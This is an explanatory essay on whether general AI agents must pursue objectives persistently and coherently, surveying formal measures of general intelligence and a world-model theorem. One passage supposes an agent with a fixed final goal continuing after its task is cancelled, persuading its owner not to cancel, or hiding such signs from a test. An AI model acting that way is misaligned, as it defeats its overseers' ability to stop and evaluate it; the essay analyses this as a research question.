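# Whether general agents must pursue one objective steadily, and what general optimisation requires

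## What it means for a general agent to pursue an objective coherently

A general agent is one that performs well across a wide range of goals, environments or both. People fit that description fairly well, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) hope to build machines that do. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent must also hold steadily to a goal, and whether a single goal must underlie all its others.

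An assistant may answer a thousand unrelated requests well, such as translating a recipe, explaining a tax form or repairing a spreadsheet formula. Each request ends with the reply, and none depends on an earlier one. By contrast, a manager who must keep a bakery solvent for a year has to order flour, set prices, pay wages and find a mechanic when the oven fails. Each of these jobs is easier than the hardest of the assistant's requests, but a bad flour contract she signs in March can bankrupt the bakery in October.

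The assistant is general in an obvious sense, though it never has to stick with a goal. The manager has to stick with one for a year, but her preferences needn't be orderly. She could dither between two suppliers all spring and still pay the rent. The bakery needn't serve a lifelong purpose of hers either, since she could sell it on 31 December and train as a nurse.

AI researchers have tested language models as business managers. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, managing stock, orders, prices and daily fees. They found that models highly skilled at short, isolated tasks often failed to perform coherently over a long run. In *MerchantBench*, eight models ran an online store for 365 simulated days, and the best set-up finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. A poor balance doesn't by itself show that a model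 stopped pursuing the goal, because a shopkeeper can try hard all year and still price badly.

### Agent, policy, objective and horizon

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" to mean something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. The environment is everything outside the agent that it can observe and that its actions can change. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent has observed, and any goal someone has given it, to its next action. A policy need not involve deliberation. A chess program that searches possible continuations before it moves has a policy, and so does a trained neural network that can propose a move immediately.

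The standard mathematical model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process. As an example, a delivery robot moves around a storeroom floor of nine squares, three by three, starting in the bottom-left corner. The *states* are the squares it can stand on, and the *actions* are the moves up, down, left and right. A *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the robot ends up on square s′ after taking action a on square s. On this floor, a move works nine times in ten; otherwise the robot stays where it is. The process is "Markov" because this probability depends only on the present square and the action, not on how the robot got there. A *reward* is a numerical score for what happens. The robot gets 1 for reaching the shelf just above the starting corner and 3 for reaching the oven in the opposite corner, and the run ends at either. A *discount factor*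 γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every move made before the one that earns it.

A policy for this floor consists of seven arrows, one on each square where the run continues. Which arrows are best depends on γ. If we ignore the spinning wheels, the shelf gives a reward of 1 on the first move, while the oven gives 3 on the fourth, which is worth 3γ³ at the start. That is about 2.19 when γ = 0.9, so the robot should cross the floor to the oven, but only 0.375 when γ = 0.5, so it should go to the shelf. The best choice changes near γ = 0.69.

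That switch is a matter of horizon, which is how far ahead, in time or steps, the consequences that matter for an objective lie. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) measure a task's horizon by the number of decisions or actions needed to finish it. This makes horizon a property of the task, so the bakery year has a long horizon whoever runs the bakery. They distinguish this from the "time horizon" used to score AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a fixed reliability such as 50%.

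An objective is whatever an agent's behaviour is judged by or directed at. It may be a reward (as on the storeroom floor), a utility function (which assigns every outcome a number for its worth) or a goal state. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) drop the reward and the discount factor from the Markov decision process and specify goals separately. Each of their goals is a set of target states plus a time operator such as "next" or "eventually", so "eventually reach the oven" is one goal and "be on the shelf square next" is another. Goals can also form a sequence, whose depth is the number of sub-goals in it. Depth can differ from horizon because "eventually reach the oven" has depth one however many moves it takes.

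Richens and colleagues treat an agent as a single policy that takes in the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. The same robot can therefore serve any number of goals, which makes it a simple example of a general agent. An agent is myopic if it is competent only at goals settled by the immediate result of its next action. The thousand-request assistant may be myopic if a whole reply counts as one action, but it isn't if each word does.

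An agent can do well when judged by an objective without being directed at it. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second now loses to almost anyone. An observer who assumed that both programs were aiming to win would predict the first program's play well under the new rules and the second's badly.

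*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) disputes that such tests settle the matter. It finds problems with definitions based on behaviour and with those based on an agent's inner mechanism, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If that is right, it weakens claims about an agent's ultimate goal more than claims about whether it completed a task.

### Four things that go by the name of coherence

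Sohl-Dickstein (2023) asked six colleagues to rank sixty entities, including animals, well-known people, institutions and AI models, by coherence. Hoping to make the question clearer, he phrased it in several ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Five other colleagues ranked the same entities by intelligence. The intelligence rankings were similar, but the coherence rankings differed widely, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that his raters had understood the question differently. This is plausible, because "coherence" can refer to at least four properties, and an entity can do well on one of his phrasings and badly on another.

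The idea of preference consistency comes from decision theory. On the classical account, which Bengio and colleagues trace to Ramsey, Savage, and von Neumann and Morgenstern, a rational agent acts as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose whatever maximises its expected utility. Its preferences must therefore obey certain axioms. One of them, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers rye flour to wheat and wheat to spelt also prefers rye to spelt. If a buyer has the first two preferences but prefers spelt to rye, a miller can charge her one euro to swap rye for spelt, another to swap spelt for wheat and a third to swap wheat for rye, leaving her with the flour she started with and three euros less.

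An agent can have consistent preferences without being coherent in any other way. The head of a hotel's purchasing office, for example, might rank every supplier in one strict order, so that no series of switches to suppliers she prefers could bring her back to the one she started with. The office would still be incoherent in other ways if one clerk placed orders and another cancelled them as unauthorised, if it gave up on any supplier who didn't answer the telephone, and if whether flour arrived on a given Monday depended on which clerk opened the post.

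Task persistence means continuing to act towards the current goal, despite obstacles, until the agent achieves it or someone withdraws it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a closely related property, "execution coherence", in which an agent later carries out the plan it chooses now, without other priorities displacing it. He lists this separately from the time horizon of the agent's concerns. The two are distinct, since an agent may care about results ten years away but keep abandoning its plans for reaching them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, scores persistence separately from the consistency of a system's reasoning, on a scale from two or three steps up to long-term plans that survive mild disturbance. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the ability to follow instructions does not necessarily carry over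 to long horizons, where agents remain vulnerable to distraction and accumulated error.

An agent can pursue an objective persistently without pursuing it coherently. Suppose two children are searching a beach for a lost ring and won't stop until they find it or their mother calls them home. Each shovels sand onto the patch the other has just cleared. They also trade their spade to a cousin for a rake, the rake for a sieve, and the sieve for the original spade, giving the cousin a sweet each time. Some days they find the ring within an hour, and other days their mother calls them home first.

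Integration is how far an agent's parts and activities work together instead of at cross purposes. Sohl-Dickstein's raters had to judge integration when he asked them about self-undermining behaviour. A jazz trio can be highly integrated because each player listens to the others and fits in, even if the trio drops a tune as soon as it gets bored and sounds different every night. Its group preferences can even be circular. Suppose the pianist ranks ballad over blues over waltz, the bassist blues over waltz over ballad, and the drummer waltz over ballad over blues. By majority vote, the trio then prefers the ballad to the blues, the blues to the waltz, and the waltz to the ballad, yet the players still work together perfectly on whichever tune wins the vote.

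Agreement between repeated attempts is a statistical property, which can be tested by giving a system the same task many times and checking whether it does the same thing. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition, and so is a broken model that gives the same answer to every question.

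A faulty ordering program is a slightly more complex example of this. It always picks whichever flour the menu lists first, so its choice between rye and spelt flips with the order of the menu, and a menu-writer could lead it round the miller's circle. One of its routines then places the order, another deletes it, and the program halts, so every run leaves the shelf empty.

Writers on AI agents often use "coherence" to mean a mixture of properties. Chen and colleagues call an agent coherent when its actions stay consistent with a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan, without drift, forgotten commitments or self-contradiction. This definition covers persistence and much of integration. It is a sensible requirement for software that must work for hours, but meeting it is little evidence about whether a system's preferences are transitive.

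### Three claims about what generality requires

The weakest claim is that general competence needs task persistence. An agent that kept abandoning goals halfway but still did well across a wide range of them would refute it. Whether such an agent is possible depends largely on which goals the range includes, and formal measures of generality differ on this. If every goal ends with one reply, the thousand-request assistant refutes the claim. If the range includes year-long goals with obstacles in the way, success already involves persisting, and the claim is nearly true by definition. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want from AI have fairly short horizons, though he gives helping a company grow over five years as an exception.

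The cases in between are harder. Imagine that a different temporary worker runs a bakery each day, follows a note on the counter, adds a line to it and never thinks about the year as a whole. The bakery stays solvent. This is a counterexample only if the agent is the worker rather than the whole arrangement of workers and notes. AI systems raise the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues distinguish the agent, which is the model plus the method that turns its outputs into actions, from the harness, which is the surrounding software that runs the loop, stores notes and retries failed steps. They report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A claim about what general agents need therefore has to specify which of the two it is about.

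A stronger claim is that general competence requires preferences that stay consistent over time. A counterexample would be an agent that reaches many different long goals while its preferences cycle or reverse, and that loses little as a result. A single cycle does not show that an agent is incompetent, since a manager who loses three euros to a miller through cyclic preferences can still pay the rent. The claim is also not true by definition, because Richens and colleagues define a competent agent by how close it comes to the best achievable chance of success at its goals. They impose no axioms of rational preference, and they remark that current agents do not satisfy such axioms. A defender of the claim therefore has to show that inconsistency would make an agent fail at goals within the range.

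The most demanding claim is that a general agent needs a fixed final objective, one that it keeps for its whole existence and that all its other goals serve. This is close to what Sohl-Dickstein called "supercoherence", the assumption, common in arguments about AI risk, that a superintelligent machine would pursue one well-defined goal far more single-mindedly than any human or institution does. But a fixed final objective does not guarantee task persistence, since a bakery owner who cares only about money will close the bakery in June if a better investment turns up.

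An agent would count against the fixed-objective claim if it pursued one goal until it finished or someone withdrew the goal, and then took up an unrelated one, with no further goal that both served. But a defender of the claim can always propose a further goal, such as "do whatever the current request asks". *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* does not count "follow this particular policy" as a goal, largely for this reason, though its author says he knows of no theoretical way to draw the line.

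A better test is whether the agent behaves as its supposed final objective predicts. If its final objective is to keep a bakery solvent, it has a reason to carry on after the owner cancels the job, or to talk her out of cancelling, whereas an agent that only ever had the assignment does not. Even an agent whose final objective is to "satisfy whatever request is current" would have a reason to steer customers towards easy requests. If no such behaviour appears when tasks end or between tasks, the final objective adds nothing to the description of the agent, although an agent that knew about the test might hide the signs.

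## Competing accounts of general optimisation capacity

To optimise is to bring about outcomes that rank high on some objective. A general optimiser can do this for many objectives. Researchers have proposed several methods to select and weight these objectives, and the choice between these methods partly settles in advance whether a general agent has to be persistent.

### Accepting any goal as input

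Liron Shapira (2023), in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), calls an AI goal-complete if it can take any goal as input and output actions that effectively steer the future towards it. He models the term on Turing-completeness, the property of a machine that can run any program. In the 1970s, a video game such as Breakout had its own circuit. Engineers later put general-purpose chips into almost everything, so the chips in a toothbrush and a microwave oven now differ mainly in their programs. Shapira expects AI to develop the same way, towards a general system for steering the future, with the goal specified separately.

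The same optimiser could be set to keep a bakery solvent this year and to drive it out of business the next, so the definition doesn't require a fixed final objective. Armstrong similarly argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, because the best theoretical methods for maximising reward work for whatever reward signal a designer gives them.

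In the discussion under Shapira's post, a reader asked whether an AI that acts at random for ever is goal-complete, since it will eventually reach any goal. Such an agent can take far longer than necessary, as the delivery robot on its storeroom floor shows. Suppose the robot's goal is to reach the oven, it can pass the shelf without stopping, and its wheels never spin. If it picks one of the four directions at random each time, and stays put when it hits a wall, it takes 27 moves on average to get from its corner to the oven, while the direct route takes four. The gap can be much wider on a larger problem. If a lock opens only for one sequence of 20 turns, with four options at each turn, a random agent needs about 1.1 trillion attempts on average.

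Shapira replied that an agent which steers very slowly or very weakly is a degenerate case of the concept. He described people as goal-complete because many of them can make plans that they expect to do much better than chance on a very broad range of objectives. This is a sensible repair, but the concept still depends mostly on the word "effectively". Turing-completeness can ignore efficiency because a program has a correct output, which a slow machine can still produce. Steering is a matter of degree, and goal-completeness provides no scale for measuring how well an agent does it.

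The random agent is also guaranteed to reach every goal only in worlds where no mistake is permanent. For example, a manager who signs flour contracts at random will probably bankrupt the bakery before she has a good year.

### Why no optimiser wins on all objectives at once

In the same discussion, the reader raised a more technical objection, arguing that the no-free-lunch theorem implies random action does as well as a superintelligence when performance is averaged over all possible goals. Wolpert and Macready proved this theorem for search in 1997, and an example with three jars of yeast is enough to show how it works.

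A baker has three jars of yeast, A, B and C. The yeast in each is either alive or dead, so there are eight possible arrangements. He wants to find live yeast by opening as few jars as possible, and he never opens the same jar twice. He could open A, then B, then C, or he could open C first and use an elaborate rule to choose between A and B. If all eight arrangements count equally, the choice of method makes no difference, because whatever he has seen, an unopened jar holds live yeast in exactly half of the arrangements that remain possible. With either method, he finds live yeast in the first jar in four arrangements, in the second jar in two, and in the third jar in one. In the remaining arrangement, all the yeast is dead.

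The theorem extends this to any finite set of options and any finite set of values. All search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions, if each function counts equally and the score depends only on the values that an algorithm finds at new points. Wolpert (2020) notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that a hill-descending algorithm loses to a hill-ascending one as often as it wins, even when the aim is to find low values. The result requires finite sets. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that there are no such theorems for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

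If the baker knows that exactly one jar is alive, three arrangements remain, and every method still needs two openings on average. If he also learns that the live jar is not C, starting with A and then B takes 1.5 openings on average, while starting with C takes 2.5. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on a set of functions if and only if each function is equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling a function's values among the options always gives another function in the set. Of the 255 non-empty sets of jar arrangements, only 15 are closed. This share becomes negligible as problems grow, and Igel and Toussaint think that the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed.

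Wolpert shows that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the probability distribution over problems. He uses the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that it describes the world. But he also points out that a non-uniform world doesn't by itself favour any particular algorithm. Knowing that some problems are more likely than others doesn't help in choosing an algorithm unless one knows which problems they are. No optimiser is general over all objectives weighted equally, so any useful measure of generality has to favour some problems over others.

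The theorem is a weaker argument against goal-completeness than the reader wanted, though, because it concerns a searcher who can learn about the objective only by trying options. A goal-complete AI receives its goal at the start. If someone tells the baker which jar is alive, he needs one opening instead of an average of two across the three possibilities. The reader's example was a goal that specifies the position of every atom in the universe. A superintelligence and a random agent would do about equally badly on nearly all such goals, but only because neither can reach them.

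The difficulty returns when the agent is uncertain about the world, because even if an agent can accept arbitrary goals, it can't do well in arbitrary environments. Suppose every rule linking actions to results is equally likely, and nothing the robot has seen bears on what its next action will do. Telling it to go to the oven then doesn't help, because it has no reason to think that "up" will move it up.

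### Weighting environments by their simplicity

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, choose a definite weighting. They start from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent's policy, which may use the whole history of its actions, observations and rewards. The environment μ gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given that history. E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ.

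K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit. An environment with a 3-bit description has weight 1/8, and one with a 5-bit description has weight 1/32. If these were the only two environments, a specialist with a perfect score in the complex one and zero in the simple one would get about 0.03 overall, while an agent that scored one half in both would get about 0.08.

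Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns should do well on average if simple environments count for more.

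The measure gives some plausible rankings. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because Deep Blue does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly in almost all others. Their measure weights environments by complexity, not difficulty. A complex environment can still be very easy, for example if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

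They also cap the total reward and let each environment determine when it is given, which avoids setting one horizon for every task. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent effectively looks about 20 steps ahead, and whatever factor they chose, some task would need a longer view. In their playground example, an agent that maximises only its next reward rests at the bottom of a slide forever, although climbing and sliding down would earn about five times as much over two steps.

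An environment in E may give no reward until a million steps have passed. Such a delay can reduce the environment's weight, because the program has to specify how long the delay lasts. A number picked at random from the first million takes about 20 bits to write down, which could reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. A round number has a shorter description, so it reduces the weight less. The measure therefore includes very long tasks, but their weight depends on how briefly a program can describe them.

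A high-scoring agent has to persist wherever reward comes late, though it may drop a plan as soon as it expects more reward from another. It pursues reward the whole time it is in an environment, but one environment may reward winning at chess and another guessing coin tosses. Legg and Hutter accept that the goal is "fixed" in a narrow sense, since the agent always maximises a reward signal. They call it flexible in a broader sense, since anything can trigger the reward, just as a dog that only wants treats can learn any number of tricks. An agent never has to carry one environment's goal into the next to score well. The thesis that reward is enough to produce intelligence relies on the same ambiguity about what counts as one goal.

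No program can calculate the score exactly, because none can calculate K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. A tester could use randomly generated programs as environments and weight the results, but this would only estimate the score from a finite sample.

### How far the ranking depends on the reference machine

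A more serious objection is that Legg and Hutter's measure depends on the computer used to define complexity, K. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translating program, so switching computers changes K by no more than the length of a translator. But an environment's weight is 2^-K, so a 100-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of up to 2^100.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of reference machine can distort agents' scores. Their construction works for any policy a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves like the usual weighted mixture of environments while the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Any agent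 that acts loses almost its whole score, while doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

AIXI's score also depends on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that weights every environment by its simplicity, updates on what it observes and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it. It gets the highest possible score when the test uses the same reference machine as AIXI, but Leike and Hutter prove that with a different machine in the test, it can score close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

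For agents with a limited lifetime, they also build a machine on which every policy gets the same score. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. With this machine, the no-free-lunch result applies to a measure that Legg and Hutter thought was safe from it because its weights are not uniform.

Prediction is less vulnerable to a bad choice of weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when a simplicity-weighted predictor guesses a computable sequence, changing the reference machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, so it can correct a bad starting assumption, but an agent that expects disaster if it moves never makes the move that would prove it wrong. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI predicts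 sequences successfully when its horizon is one step, because expected later harm can't deter it. The choice of weights therefore matters most for agents that look far ahead.

Legg and Hutter foresaw part of the problem, but expected switching between simple reference machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only machines with a short translator to some accepted machine, but the same question then applies to the accepted machine. Leike and Hutter's results show that the formula can't rule out a high rating for doing nothing until someone has justified a choice of machine, but they don't show that a reasonable version of the measure would give that rating.

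The appeal to simplicity can be disputed even once the machine is fixed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Wolpert similarly says that attempts to refute the no-free-lunch theorem with algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind Kolmogorov complexity, assume a particular distribution over problems. Such an assumption is legitimate in a definition, but the resulting score then measures generality relative to the chosen distribution.

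### Counting optimisation in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), measures an agent's optimisation power by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's preferences, as the one it achieved. The power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. A share of one quarter gives 2 bits, and a share of one thousandth gives about 10.

A courier must pass 20 junctions with four exits each, and only one route leads to the address. There are 4^20, or 2^40, possible routes, so success is worth 40 bits. A clerk sorts 20 letters into four trays, with one correct tray for each letter. Each correct choice is worth 2 bits, so all 20 together are worth 40 bits. The totals agree because the probabilities of independent choices multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

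Adding the bits doesn't capture the difference between the two jobs, because a single mistake makes the courier fail but has little effect on the clerk's result. If the clerk misplaces one letter, her 19 correct choices are still worth 38 bits. If the courier takes one wrong exit, he gets zero bits, because all failures rank equally and every possible outcome is therefore at least as good as his. If each of them makes the right choice 90% of the time, the clerk averages 36 bits, while the courier arrives on only 12% of his runs and averages about 5.

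Delayed feedback widens the gap. A new clerk who learns at once whether each letter is in the right tray needs at most 80 tries to place all 20 letters. A new courier who learns only at the end whether his route was right may have to try a trillion routes. If someone at each junction told him whether his last turn was correct, and let him go back when it wasn't, his job would be no harder to learn than hers. Long tasks are hard partly because their steps depend on each other and their results arrive late, and the total number of bits doesn't measure either of these.

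A 40-bit success is also poor evidence of persistence. A courier with the route written on a card can forget the address and still arrive by reading one line at each junction. A task can need a great deal of persistence but few bits. If a billion of the trillion routes led to the address, arriving would be only about a 10-bit success, but the courier would still have to make 20 turns in heavy traffic.

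The score also depends on what counts as a possible outcome. If the outcomes are the nine squares where the robot could end up, reaching the oven scores about 3.2 bits. If they are the 256 possible sequences of four moves, only six of which lead to the oven, reaching it scores about 5.4 bits. Both ways of counting are valid, so Yudkowsky's measure needs a baseline, much as Legg and Hutter's needs a reference machine.

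Bits measure how well an agent did at one objective, so a specialist can score very highly. *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) instead defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, taking into account the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter disagree about resources, and would count a giant table of precomputed answers as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. Neither of Yudkowsky's essays gives a rule for weighting one domain against another, though the no-free-lunch theorem makes such weighting hard to avoid.

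### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by the behaviour of a whole physical system. An optimising system tends to evolve towards a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. One example is a building crew together with its bricks and timber. If a storm knocks down a wall, the crew rebuilds it, and the site still ends up as a house.

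A ball in a bowl also qualifies as an optimising system, because it rolls back to the bottom after a push. Flint compares such systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can withstand, how large the disturbances can be, and how easily someone could redirect the system to a different target. The ball withstands pushes but little else, and changing its target requires a new bowl. A construction crew can cope with storms, illness and late deliveries, and needs only new drawings to switch to building a school.

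Flint's account nearly reverses the logic of goal-completeness. Flint treats something close to task persistence as part of what optimisation means, and the ability to serve many goals as an extra that some systems have. Armstrong uses a similar informal test for whether an agent has goals at all, which is that it should achieve similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, an agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals.

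A fair convergence test for a general agent keeps the instruction the same and changes other things, for instance by deleting a file or sending the wrong delivery. A language model trained only to continue text will produce something quite different if its opening words change. This may look like a failure to converge, but if the opening words state the goal, a general agent should end up somewhere different when they change.

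Orders to stop raise a harder problem. Suppose the owner of the building site cancels construction of the house. If her message counts as a disturbance, a crew that ignores it is more robust than one that stops work. But task persistence, as defined earlier, ends when someone withdraws the goal. Robustness and task persistence therefore agree only if cancelling the job counts as giving the system a new target.

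Flint's definition sets no limit on how long convergence may take, so random action can pass this test too. If the run ends when the robot reaches the oven, a randomly moving robot will eventually get there from every square, even after a shove. The robot fails if the floor has a pit it can't climb out of, or if it has to stay at the oven.

### Indexing generality by an expert's working time

In *Clarifying and Predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would need to be good at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage. A one-month AGI would also need to carry out medium-term plans, such as founding a start-up. Ngo extends the idea to teams by comparing a system with a group of experts working together for time t.

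The thousand-request assistant could be a one-minute AGI, while running the bakery is a task for a one-year AGI. Whether generality requires persistence therefore depends on the length of time, t. This time-based measure is also easier to test than a sum over all computable environments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a similar measure based on how long tasks take skilled humans.

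Ngo's weighting comes from the list of tasks. "Most cognitive tasks" has no definite meaning until someone decides which tasks are on the list and what counts as one task. The comparison also favours work for which human experts exist. This bias is reasonable for judging which jobs an AI could do, but less suitable for comparing an octopus with a chess program.

The time a task takes an expert, t, is also an imperfect guide to how long an agent must hold on to a goal. A clerk might need a month to sort 100,000 letters, but each letter is a separate job, so a machine that kept no memory between letters could sort them all. Proving a theorem might also take an expert a month, but a mistake in the first week could ruin all the work that follows. A machine may also find a shortcut and finish in one step what takes a person weeks, in which case it can succeed at a task with a large t without persistence.

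### What each account builds in

Of the five accounts, only Yudkowsky's requires the agent to have ordered preferences, because he uses them to rank outcomes. Legg and Hutter judge an agent by an external reward, so an agent whose own preferences cycled could still score well if the cycles reduced its reward only slightly. The table compares what the accounts assume about persistence and final objectives.

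| Account | What it ranges over | How it weights cases | Where the horizon enters | Does it build in task persistence? | Does it build in a fixed final objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-completeness | Any goal that someone gives the system | Gives no rule | In the goal itself | Only for goals that need it | No, the goal is an input |
| Universal intelligence | All computable environments with total reward of at most 1 | Simple environments count more, relative to a reference machine | In when each environment pays its reward | Yes for reward where it comes late, though plans may change | One reward throughout each environment, but a different one in each |
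| Optimisation power in bits | The possible outcomes of one attempt | By a baseline distribution over outcomes | Nowhere directly | No | No, only a ranking of outcomes for that attempt |
| Flint's optimising system | Starting configurations and disturbances | Gives no single score; withstanding more disturbances means more robustness | In the time the system takes to converge | Yes, within the basin of attraction | Only a target for as long as the description applies |
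| t-AGI | Cognitive tasks, with time t for the experts | By the number of tasks on the list | In t | Indirectly, for long tasks that don't split into separate jobs | No |

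## Why success at long sequences of goals requires a model of the world

AI researchers have long disagreed about whether a capable agent needs a world model, meaning information that can be used to predict what state follows each action in each state. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent could behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. Developers have since trained agents with no explicit model to do a wide range of tasks. Richens and colleagues prove that even such an agent contains a world model if it succeeds at long enough sequences of goals, because anyone who can query its policy can work out how its environment behaves.

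### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state exactly, and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

The storeroom floor fits this description if the robot can keep driving after it reaches the shelf or the oven. The bakery doesn't fit, because flour prices drift, the manager can't see what a rival is planning, and no sequence of actions leads back from bankruptcy.

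A composite goal consists of alternatives, each of which may be a sequence of sub-goals. In one of Richens and colleagues' examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a composite goal is the depth of its longest alternative.

Two numbers define an agent's competence, a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every composite goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so failures that no agent could avoid don't count against it. If the best possible maintenance robot would succeed 80% of the time, a failure rate of 0.25 allows a success rate as low as 60%.

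Theorem 1 states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Reading a probability from the agent's bets

The proof is a procedure for finding P̂. Suppose someone spills oil in the robot's starting corner, so that "up" now takes the robot to the shelf half the time and otherwise leaves it in place. An investigator has a copy of the robot's policy but has never seen the floor, and she wants to know how often "up" works from that corner.

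She gives the robot an either-or goal. Both alternatives require it to make ten tries at moving "up" from the corner, returning by any route after each success. The robot opens with "up" to bet that at most k tries will reach the shelf, or with "right" to bet that more than k will. This opening move doesn't count as a try.

When k is 4, there is a 38% chance of at most four successes and a 62% chance of more, so a perfect robot opens with "right". When k is 5, the two chances swap, and it opens with "up". The investigator raises k by one each time until the opening move changes to "up". Here that happens at five out of ten, so she estimates the probability of success as 0.5. She can do the same for every square, move and outcome until she has the whole transition function.

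She doesn't have to watch the robot make the ten tries, because its first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely. She also doesn't need to test every composite goal. The procedure uses one either-or goal for each value of k, and Richens and colleagues note that a binary search would need fewer. With 100 tries, a binary search would take about seven queries for each transition.

A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot may take any bet that is at least half as likely to win as the better one. It can switch to "up" as early as k = 4, because 38% is more than half of 62%, but not at k = 3, where the chances are 17% and 83%. It can also delay the switch until k = 6. The investigator's estimate could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

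### How accurate the model has to be

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for moving "up" from the corner and one for the result. The opening move adds one more, so a goal with 25 tries has a depth of 51. The table applies Theorem 1 to the oily corner, where P = 0.5.

| Goal depth n | Number of tries | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
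| 201 | 100 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 20,001 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the agent may do only 1% as well as the best possible agent. Its policy must still contain an estimate of the probability that is accurate to within 0.05, because the agent maintains that 1% on extremely deep goals.

Richens and colleagues also state that when δ is small and n is large, the error scales as δ/√n + 1/n, which falls faster than the bound in the table. Their appendix explains both results. The bound in the table has to cover agents with any failure rate, so they derive it from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its average. When δ = 0, this bound guarantees only that the agent switches bets within one standard deviation of the average. In 100 tries at the oily corner, the average number of successes is 50 and the standard deviation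 is 5, so the switch can be up to 5 successes out of 100 from the average, which gives the 0.05 in the table.

But a perfect agent switches at the median, which is never more than one success away from the average. Its real error is therefore about 1 in 100, and the general bound is several times too large. If the agent has a small failure rate δ, the switch can drift from the median by a fraction of the standard deviation proportional to δ, which produces the δ/√n term. For a nearly perfect agent, quadrupling the number of tries at first cuts the error to about a quarter. Once the 1/n term is very small, each quadrupling only halves the remaining error.

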